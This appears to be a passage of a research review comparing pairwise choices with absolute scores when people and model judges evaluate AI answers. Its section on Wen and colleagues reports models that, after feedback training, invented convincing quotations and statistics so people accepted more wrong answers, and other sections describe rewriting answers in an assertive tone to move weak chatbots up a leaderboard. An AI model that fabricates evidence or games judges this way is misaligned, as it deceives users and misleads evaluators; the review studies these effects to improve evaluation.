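In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that polishes the wording of two harmless answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although most people would rather have the first. Two people could also make identical choices on every prompt and still disagree about which model is better, because they care about different prompts. A training method that uses only their choices must treat them alike, so it cannot satisfy both.

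Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that the problem remains even with unlimited, error-free choices. Suppose a quick method scores 10, 10 and 0 on three prompts, and a careful method scores 9 on each. The quick method wins two of the three choices but totals 20 points to the careful method's 27. If the model can't tell beforehand which prompts need care, training on choices pushes it towards the quick method. The researchers think this may be why such training has done little for careful reasoning, where a model often stops to check its work. But their theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show how much ordinary training loses.

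Choices do contain some information about strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that larger differences produce more lopsided choices, which a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to match. But Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone would reject an answer for an obvious typo or for dangerous medical advice, so the choices would be equally lopsided even though the typo is trivial. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, so they don't show how lopsided repeated choices would be.

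The researchers' own solution is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments, which took 6% to 10% longer than plain choices. They saw both answers and priced the difference, so this is not absolute scoring. The researchers reject ordinary rating scales, on which a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. Their argument supports recording how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which a comparison can do.

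| Share of pairs where the trained model favoured the preferred answer | Plain choices | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs into substance and style. The last row suggests that a model trained on plain choices learns people's taste in style more readily than one trained on prices. But both models did worse than chance on substance, and the researchers give no margins of error, so this is only a hint that recording the strength of preferences could reduce the style advantage.

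Other work from 2026 also uses strength of preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that models can learn faster from fewer examples when the training data includes how far apart two answers are, and that the training tolerates some error in those gaps. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded choices such as "slightly better", and its models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

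Developers need scores that are comparable across prompts when they select training data from answers to many questions. A reward model trained on pairwise choices learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to its rewards for every answer about tax law would leave all its choices unchanged. This offset is harmless when the model picks the best of 64 answers to one question. But if a developer used the rewards to select the best 30% of answers to thousands of questions, the tax answers would displace better ones.

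In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured the effect of training a reward model only on the differences between answers. They trained one model to match both these differences and each prompt's average human score, and a second to match only the differences. The second was slightly more accurate at picking the better of two answers to a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each model selected the top 30% of answers across 1,123 prompts, the first model's selection had an average human score 0.12 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. On another dataset, it led an ordinary model trained on choices between answers by 0.18 points. They have not shown that the better selection produces a better chatbot.

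A model can be good at choosing between answers but poor at scoring them. *RRC* (2026) trained two kinds of reward model on the same choices. The kind that writes out its verdict ranked answers much better than the kind that outputs a number. But when the researchers turned its verdicts into scores to train a chatbot, the chatbot improved only slightly.

Developers with a limited budget could collect both kinds of judgment. In simulations for *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) found that a mixture can beat either format alone when the order of the best items matters most. Cheap scores are used to identify the likely leaders, and the rest of the budget is spent on comparing them. The simulated judges had no preference for style, so the gain came from reducing noise, and a bias that affects both formats would remain.

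## Confident wrong answers shown to people, alone and beside another answer

Unlike the translation and Alpaca studies, some studies have varied how confident an AI answer sounds and counted the errors people notice. Others have shown people several answers that disagree. No experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either score single answers or choose between two while varying the tone and keeping the accuracy fixed, so the effect of a second answer on how people judge confident errors must partly be inferred.

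### Assertive and hesitant answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

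| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked factual errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in hesitant ones, although the researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each version, so the assertive answers may not have been worse. Chance is less likely to explain the difference in how often crowd workers marked errors.

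The instructions changed more than tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and models told to be hesitant refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%.

The crowd workers saw two answers at a time, from different models, and marked each one separately. The effect therefore occurred even with a second answer on the screen. But nobody chose the second answer to contradict the first, and two product descriptions can differ without either exposing an error in the other.

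A separate group scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. These scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a third group found the answers. Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may sound more assertive. In another part of the study, though, factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did.

### The same reasoning in three tones

That study used models from 2023, and tone and content changed together. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, kept the content fixed. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and one explanation, written by GPT-4V, of why the behaviour was or was not acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and gave each of the others one flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

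They then randomly gave each explanation a hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt") tone. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
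| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people about 10 percentage points less likely to report an error than a hedged one. The rates for each tone seem to include intact explanations, since they are all below the average of about 58% for the three kinds of flawed explanation. In the intact explanations, 15.5% of people reported an error that wasn't there, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for explanations with a missing step, so people probably missed more real errors too.

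Tone hardly affected agreement or trust. If we treat trust as an absolute score, the confident version had a style advantage of only 0.14 points over the hedged one, well within chance. This may be because participants had just looked for errors, or because they already had their own views on the moral question. A tone that hides errors does not always raise scores.

People found contradictions (69%) and invented details (66%) much more often than missing steps (39%). Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common flaw in explanations from six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between 35% and 50% of the newer models' explanations also contained words that expressed certainty. A second answer that includes the missing step might make the gap easier to notice, but nobody in this experiment saw one.

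*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that, in three rounds of chatbot evaluations, people recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on raters' judgments teaches a model to give answers that merely seem right. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name for such training.)

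In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They saw two possible answers, but the model argued only for the one it had picked. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers collected these judgments for the same models before and after training.

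| Task and reward | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

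People accepted the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall, but the answers were barely more accurate. In one reading test, people did worse than chance. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people roughly 15 minutes to read.

Besides changing their tone, the trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, such as quotations with statistics, and argued more consistently. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the error.

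It is less clear that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that that study's training code had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it may have learned to be persuasive instead. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

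Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the reading task with the Arena-based reward and switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They also changed the prompts, so the corrections may not account for the whole improvement. Wen's team told them that the limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design, but the original paper does not mention it.

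The critique by Chandna and colleagues weakens the claim that standard training causes the problem. They did not repeat the human tests, so the critique does not affect the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. They still think training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already led to this in real products.

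### Several answers that agree or disagree

Training had made the reading models contradict themselves less, but a second answer that disagreed with the first could put a contradiction back. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to such disagreements. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an answer, read one, two or three AI-written passages, and then answered again without looking anything up. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

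The table shows how many people switched answers, among those whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of their passages.

| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When the passages agreed, almost everyone adopted their answer, even if it was wrong. All seven people who started with the right answer and read two wrong passages switched to the wrong answer, Germany.

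Fewer people followed the majority when one passage disagreed. But they resisted a correct majority about as often as an incorrect one; 71% switched when the majority was correct and 69% when it was incorrect. The disagreement seems to have made people more sceptical in general, but not much better at telling which passage was right.

Lee and colleagues are more hopeful, reporting that disagreement between passages improved scores on three questions about the topic, particularly for people who read two passages. However, this benefit appears only in a regression that adjusts for the share of passages that were right. Passages disagree exactly when some are right and others are wrong, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of that share. The experiment already balanced right and wrong passages, and unadjusted average scores were similar whether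 or not the passages agreed.

The researchers also resampled their data to simulate AI models of different accuracy. Reading two passages led to slightly higher scores than reading one, and the advantage grew as the simulated model became more accurate. But a more accurate model contradicts itself less often, so the gain may have come partly from reading correct information twice.

Participants' comments support both predictions about comparison. One wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. The passages had similar styles, so the experiment could not measure how often a more confident tone would have decided their choice.

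### Listing the facts before comparing

What judges do before they compare answers may also matter. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, describe an evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency. AI systems searched a large collection of documents and wrote reports of up to 1,024 words with citations, and people then compared the reports side by side.

The team entered two systems in this comparison, one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For 17 topics, assessors judged the reports as a whole. For another 25, they first used source documents to list the facts a good report needed. An AI model separately scored how many essential facts each report covered.

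| | Judged as a whole | Judged after listing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Essential facts covered, GLM-5 system | 85.3% | 55.0% |
| Essential facts covered, GPT-5.6 Sol system | 89.2% | 68.4% |
| Bradley–Terry rating, GLM-5 system | 1213 | 1049 |
| Bradley–Terry rating, GPT-5.6 Sol system | 1063 | 1125 |

Assessors who judged whole reports preferred the GLM-5 system on 13 of 17 topics, although its reports covered slightly fewer facts. This preference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). On school safety, the GLM-5 report covered a third of the listed facts and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the GPT-5.6 Sol report covered five sixths and won six of 14.

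The preference reversed when assessors listed the facts first, as we would expect if the list drew their attention to content. But the reversal could easily be chance (*p* = 0.11), and the two sets used different topics. The gap in coverage was also more than three times as large for the second set, so the GPT-5.6 Sol system might have won there even without the list. On one of those topics, the GLM-5 system mistakenly submitted a single 21-word sentence and lost all eight comparisons.

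It is also unclear whether style explains the first result. The GLM-5 reports were easier to read on all 17 topics, with sentences averaging 22 words instead of 35. But the preference for them was not reliably stronger on topics where the difference in readability was larger, so Zendel and colleagues treat readability as only a possible cause. High coverage also doesn't establish accuracy, because a report can include every listed fact and still make false claims.

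### When a second answer should help

A second answer can expose an error in the first only if the two disagree on that point. When Lee and colleagues compared pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question, the most common difference was in wording alone. If both answers contain the same error in different words, the second seems to confirm the first, and a rater who has to choose between them will probably pick the more confident one. Answers from different models may disagree more often, though different models can also repeat the same popular misconceptions.

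When two answers disagree, the rater needs a way to find out which is right, such as the original text that translators can check. Lee's participants had no such help, so some followed the majority or their own earlier answer.

Having the material needed to check an answer is not enough if checking takes too long. Wen's evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and Hosking's crowd workers had the web but earned only 60 pence for marking each pair of answers. Links to sources may make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Showing people the model's confidence may help less. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that confidence scores adjusted people's trust but did not improve their decisions,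 because people still could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

The size of the difference in tone also matters. In the first section's worked example, the wrong answer gained 0.7 points more from its tone than the correct one did. The table extends that example to a much smaller difference and gives the chance that the correct answer comes out ahead, again assuming that seeing the answers together doubles the difference.

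| | Tone worth 0.7 points | Tone worth 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Judged separately, error not found | 34% | 66% |
| Judged together, error not found | 8% | 61% |
| Judged together, error found | 76% | 99% |

Comparison does better than separate judgment only if it leads raters to find the error at least 38% of the time with the larger difference in tone, or at least 14% with the smaller one. If seeing the answers together doesn't exaggerate tone, every additional error raters find is a gain.

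These thresholds depend on invented numbers, but they show that researchers would need to measure how often a disagreement leads people to find the error and how much it magnifies the effect of tone. Translators with the original text might well pass the 38% mark, but people with no medical knowledge who vote on two answers about drug interactions without looking anything up probably would not.

Park and colleagues' materials could be adapted to test whether seeing a second answer changes the effect of a confident tone. Some participants would see a flawed explanation alone, and others would see it beside a sound explanation that reached the opposite verdict. In each group, the flawed explanation would sound confident for half the participants and hedged for the other half. Everyone would say whether it contained an error, so scores would not have to be converted into choices. Detecting a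 10-point change in the effect of tone would take about 3,100 people, roughly four times as many as in the original experiment. Asking some participants to score the explanations and others to choose between them would also separate the effect of seeing two answers from the effect of having to pick one.

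## Answers rewritten to sound confident, shown to model judges

Unlike the experiments on people, some experiments on model judges have varied both tone and judging format. A model can score an answer and later compare it with another without retaining anything from the first reading. In April 2025, Tripathi and colleagues told AI models to rewrite answers to be assertive, wordy or flattering, without changing the facts or correcting mistakes. Four other models then judged the results.

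One of the original answers, to a puzzle about people getting on and off a bus, said that 15 people boarded at the terminal, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version reads "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal." The wordy version reaches the same number "upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated", and the flattering version opens by thanking the user for an interesting problem.

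The judges were a small and a large version each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers could read the probability each judge gave to each verdict. For absolute scoring, a judge rated one answer from 1 to 7. For pairwise comparison, it read two answers in both orders and could call a tie.

### How often a new tone changed the verdict

The first test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. The researchers recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer, and counted a flip if the rewritten answer now won.

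| Style given to the losing answer | Flips when choosing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Oddly, three such different styles had almost the same effect, though individual judges responded to them differently. The large Llama model flipped its choice for 42.5% of assertive rewrites and 32% of flattering ones, while the large Qwen model flipped more often for flattering rewrites. Part of the effect may have come from the rewriting itself. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote answers by much weaker models, such as Alpaca-13B, and may have made them clearer whatever the tone. The experiment did not include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how often verdicts change without a new style.

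Clearer writing should raise scores as well as win choices, so it does not explain why choices flipped four times as often as scores. Rounding might explain the difference. Suppose a judge values the better answer at 4.6 and the worse one at 4.0, and a confident tone adds 0.8 to the worse one. The judge now chooses the worse answer, 4.8 to 4.6. Rounded to whole numbers, the scores go from 5 and 4 to 5 and 5, a tie rather than a flip. Without noise, a bonus of less than one point cannot reverse a lead in whole-number scores, even when it reverses the choice. The average change in score would show whether tone affected the scores too, but Tripathi and colleagues do not report it.

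### Pairs that should have tied

The second test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed all three rules, then rewrote them in the three styles. The judges had instructions to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Ties when choosing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen2.5 | 7.3% | 88.0% |
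| Small Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Large Llama 3 | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Small Llama 3 | 2.4% | 84.6% |

Pairwise comparison clearly failed this test. The judges hardly used the tie option, and their choices leaned towards the rewritten answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Their average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but in comparisons they still picked winners, and often picked differently when asked again. By contrast, models comparing search results in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) called a tie in roughly 24% to 45% of cases and seldom preferred the worse result.

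Absolute scoring passed this test, but the test favors it, because a judge that gives the top mark of 7 to any answer that obeys every rule can't give a higher one for style. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as averages weighted by the judge's probabilities. Two different texts would almost never get exactly the same average, so the researchers presumably rounded the averages before counting ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that whole-number scores can be identical when the underlying probabilities differ, and that a weighted average can preserve the difference.

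Some of the ties may even have been mistakes. In one published example, the question is about the weather in the Arctic, and the answer must not contain the words "yes" or "no". The original answer complies, but the assertive version uses "no" twice, in "this is no place for the faint of heart" and "NO REAL WARMTH". A judge that followed its instructions would have scored the assertive version lower. We can't tell from one example how common such mistakes were.

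### Assertive answers that broke the rules

In the third test, the more confident answer was also the worse one. GPT-4 wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the rules, and the researchers made only these sound assertive. The two large models then judged them against answers that broke none.

Before the rewriting, judges using either format usually identified the answer that followed the rules, especially when the other broke several. After the faulty answers were rewritten to sound confident, pairwise comparison became much less accurate when only one or two rules were broken. The accuracy of absolute scoring hardly changed. This result supports scoring more strongly than the ties do, because a judge had to notice a fault to get the verdict right.

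The rewriting was imperfect here too. In one published example, an advertisement must include the word "innovative", but the assertive version omits it, while the plain version with two faults includes it. Errors like this make the assertive answers worse, which may have made scoring look steadier, but they also make the judges' choice of those answers even harder to justify.

Tripathi and colleagues then tested whether tone could move a model up a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots and made the answers of the bottom three more assertive. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed sharply when the large Llama model chose between answers, but moved less when it scored them.

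But the stable ranking that scoring produced was wrong, because it put GPT-4, the most capable of the six chatbots, in the bottom three. The comparison is also uneven. The two formats put different models at the bottom, so the researchers rewrote different answers for each.

Comparative judgments can also be inconsistent in ways that separate scores cannot. In another dataset, Llama 3 judges preferred answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 8% to 11% of cases tested. When the judges ranked three answers, replacing one sometimes reversed the order of the other two.

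### Answers built to look good

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, used 319 pairs that other researchers had designed as traps, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it. For ordinary answers, they used 1,131 human verdicts from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Traps, scoring | Traps, choosing | Ordinary answers, scoring | Ordinary answers, choosing |
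|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did better when scoring answers than when choosing between them, for both kinds of answer. But the paper gives the same 61.4% for Llama's scoring of the traps and, in another table, for its choices, so Llama's figures are unreliable.

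Every judge did better on the traps when scoring answers than when choosing between them, but the advantage fell from 16.3 points for GPT-3.5 to 1.9 for GPT-4o, which is six pairs. GPT-3.5 gained so much because it picked the trap answer in nearly two thirds of pairs when choosing. When scoring, it did only about as well as chance (50%), so scoring removed its preference for the trap answers but did not help it identify the better ones.

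Ties put scoring at a disadvantage on the ordinary MT-Bench answers. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores, and equal scores counted as a tie even if people had preferred one answer. They also tested 358 ordinary pairs from the chat part of RewardBench, using weighted-average scores and allowing no ties. On those pairs, GPT-4o was right 93.9% of the time when it chose between the answers and 90.2% when it scored each one. The pairs were different, but ties probably caused much of GPT-4o's 17-point gap between the two methods on MT-Bench.

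Which format works better then depends on how often the better-looking answer is the worse one. The traps and the RewardBench pairs both used weighted scores, so we can combine the results. The two formats are equally accurate when

share of traps = choosing's lead on ordinary pairs / (choosing's lead on ordinary pairs + scoring's lead on traps)

| Judge | Scoring's lead on traps | Choosing's lead on ordinary pairs | Share of traps at which they are equal |
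|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.3 points | 12.3 points | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0 points | 7.3 points | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 points | 3.6 points | 66% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, absolute scoring would do better than pairwise comparison only if about two thirds of the pairs were traps. This estimate is very rough because it rests on differences of 6 and 13 pairs. Few collections of ordinary answers contain so many traps, but training a model to please a judge rewards it for producing them.

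### Noticing the flaw and choosing the answer anyway

To find out why choices went wrong, Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They then read its explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer.

So the judge often noticed the problem but gave it too little weight. The translators who marked errors had a fixed penalty for each one, but this judge had no guidance on how much to penalise a broken instruction. Some of the 100 choices may also have been reasonable. One instruction asked for a witty headline summarising an article about a study that found spinach increases intelligence. People preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" The judge preferred a headline that stated the finding, and noted that the people's choice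 did not.

The researchers' remedy is PREPAIR, which has three steps:

1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer, and writes a short assessment.
2. It does the same for the second answer without seeing the first.
3. It reads both answers and both assessments, and chooses.

In the illustration, one answer, written in a cheerful tone, gives the derivative of 2*x*² + 5*x* as 2*x* + 5. The other gives only the correct derivative, 4*x* + 5. The judge writes that the first answer is wrong before it compares the two.

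As a control, they also had judges write the two assessments in the same format but with both answers in view.

| Judge | Traps, plain choice | Traps, assessed with both in view | Traps, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Assessing each answer alone made a large difference for the weaker judges, while writing assessments with both answers in view made almost none. This fits the idea that a second answer distracts a judge from the instruction. For GPT-4o, PREPAIR gained one pair out of 319 and did no better than the control.

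On ordinary answers, PREPAIR kept most of the advantage of pairwise comparison, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini each lost about three points. It needs two extra assessments per pair, but a developer can reuse an answer's assessment when comparing that answer with others.

### Robust or insensitive?

Scores on a scale too coarse to reflect a confident tone may also fail to reflect a real flaw. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an assistant misuses something the user said earlier. In one of the 403 scenarios, a user insists that a college course must be fully online but later says a hybrid course is fine. One answer recommends hybrid courses, while the other still rules them out. The researchers tried to make the two answers equal in accuracy, completeness and style. Five judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored each answer from 1 to 5 and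 separately chose the better one.

Absolute scoring rated the right answer higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two answers in 35.9%, and rated the wrong answer higher in 1.1%. Pairwise comparison picked the right answer in 89.0%. Breaking the ties at random would bring scoring up to about 81%, so the difference between the methods is smaller than it looks. But even if pairwise comparison was right on every pair that scoring got right, it must also have been right on at least 70% of the rest, so the judges could detect differences that their scores did not show.

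Style could do little to mislead the judges' choices in this test, so the test shows what coarse scores miss but not which errors they prevent. Liu and colleagues add that seeing a second answer makes the flaw easier to spot. A judge that chooses well between two answers may still miss the flaw when it sees only one, as the user of a real assistant does.

GPT-5 had the same difficulty with a much longer scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked it to score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. Across 7,000 pairs, it tied 59.8% of the time when scoring answers and 3.9% when choosing between them. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although reference ratings favoured one answer, and GPT-5's choices matched those ratings 78.5% of the time. Some of these matches may reflect shared bias if the reference ratings also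 reward style. Choosing lost its advantage in a stricter test, where judges picked the best of four answers and Landesberg accounted for the cost of comparing every pair.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, estimate that a 0–100 scale is equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, so adding numbers to a scale does little by itself. They also trained 66 models on data selected either at random or by judges using one of five formats. Selection by a judge helped, but they could not detect a difference between the formats.

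Absolute scores can hide a judge's bias as well as a flaw in an output. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested judges that listen to speech by making clips 6 decibels louder and changing nothing else. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and original clips identical scores but preferred the louder one in 59% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. All five judges that could compare clips preferred the louder ones. They also preferred the wordier of two sentences with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners, while their scores showed no consistent preference.

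SQ-LLM's identical scores are a good result for someone who wants to ignore how confident an answer sounds, even if the judge has a preference that the scores don't show. But the same scale would probably also hide a small real improvement.

Scoring was sometimes more biased than comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clips about 0.6 points higher out of 10 when they had half a second of silence at each end, but showed no preference when it compared them with the originals. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), judges' scores for text varied considerably between languages, but the judges usually still scored the better of two answers in the same language at least as high as the worse one. A bias that both answers share, such as a rater's leniency, cancels out in a comparison.

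The test with broken rules is the best evidence against the claim that scoring is insensitive. Scores barely changed when answers took an assertive tone, yet they still separated faulty answers from sound ones, which would be impossible if the judge gave every answer the same score. Both findings make sense if a broken formatting rule is worth at least a point and a confident tone is worth less than one. Ignoring a user's change of plan may often be worth less than a point too, so the score misses it as well. If so, scoring is robust only when the flaws that matter are large compared with the steps of the scale.

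Judges can also score two answers side by side without having to pick one. In *MENLO* (2025), models rated how natural answers sounded in 47 languages. They identified the better answer up to 18 percentage points more often when they scored the two together than when they scored each alone. This suggests that much of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing the second answer. *MENLO* did not test whether a confident tone affects side-by-side scores more.

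### Do newer judges still fall for tone?

The judges in both 2025 papers date from 2024 or earlier, and no study appears to have repeated their comparisons of scoring and choosing with the leading models of 2026. The closest is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), in which Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran an older set of bias tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a verdict changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from the effect of each change to an answer.

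The newer judges had little position bias, but they reacted to emotional tone and invented citations as strongly as the older judges did. They marked padding down, whereas GPT-3.5 had rewarded it. Penalizing padding can also be a bias, since all five sometimes rejected the better answer because it contained padding. Averaged over all the tests, irrelevant changes altered 8.6 to 11.3 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the newer judges, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

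The tones in this study were cheerful, sad, angry and fearful, so a confident tone might have a different effect. The rewriting may also have made answers less clear, which would be a fair reason to judge them worse. Because the judges only chose between answers, the study does not show whether tone would have influenced them less if they had scored each answer instead.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing one. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with only 3% of those with a probability above 0.9. Emotional tone, however, overturned even confident verdicts. In four of the tests, including the one for tone, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 points on about a fifth of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. A verdict alone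 can therefore hide a bias, as a rounded score can, and a developer who used the probabilities as training rewards would bring the bias back.

Layout also still sways many judges. In *Judging the Judges*, people preferred formatted text to plain text with the same content 57% of the time. On the same 30 pairs, four of the five model judges preferred the formatted text 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, did so 53% of the time, so newer judges are not necessarily less biased.

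Recent work also does not consistently favour one format. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared pairwise choices with absolute scores on replies to hateful posts and found no significant difference in how well they agreed with the reference labels, partly because many models gave every reply the same score, which turned all their pairs into ties. Qwen2.5 72B did vary its scores for coherence, and these agreed with the labels better than its pairwise choices did, with a kappa of 0.35 against 0.25.

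## Benchmarks scored by models: consistency gained and position bias added

The tests in the last section mostly counted how often a judge picked the right answer from a pair. Benchmarks average a judge's verdicts over many questions to rank whole systems, and a good ranking should not change much with a different judge. Pairwise comparison makes rankings depend less on the choice of judge but also makes them depend on which answer the judge reads first.

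*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured both effects with about 350,000 judgments. Up to 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) answered questions from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and from a set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely. Each of nine model judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Why more questions don't fix a judge's leanings

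Suppose one judge dislikes long introductions and takes half a point off every answer from a system that writes them. Asking a thousand questions instead of ten makes that system's average more precise, but it is still half a point too low. Adding a second judge without this dislike halves the error. With one judge and unlimited questions, consistency can rise only to

ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

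Variance between systems measures how much the systems' scores differ when averaged over all judges. System-by-judge variance measures how much individual judges depart from those averages for particular systems. A judge's general leniency cancels out, as it does in comparisons. The ceiling is also the expected correlation between two judges' scores for the systems if each judge scored answers to unlimited questions.

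If the variance between systems is 4 and the system-by-judge variance is 1, the ceiling is 4/5, or 0.80. Averaging two judges halves the system-by-judge variance, which raises the ceiling to 4/4.5, or 0.89.

| Questions | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges | Current judges needed for 0.8 with 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 |
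| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 |
| Anand's selection | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 |

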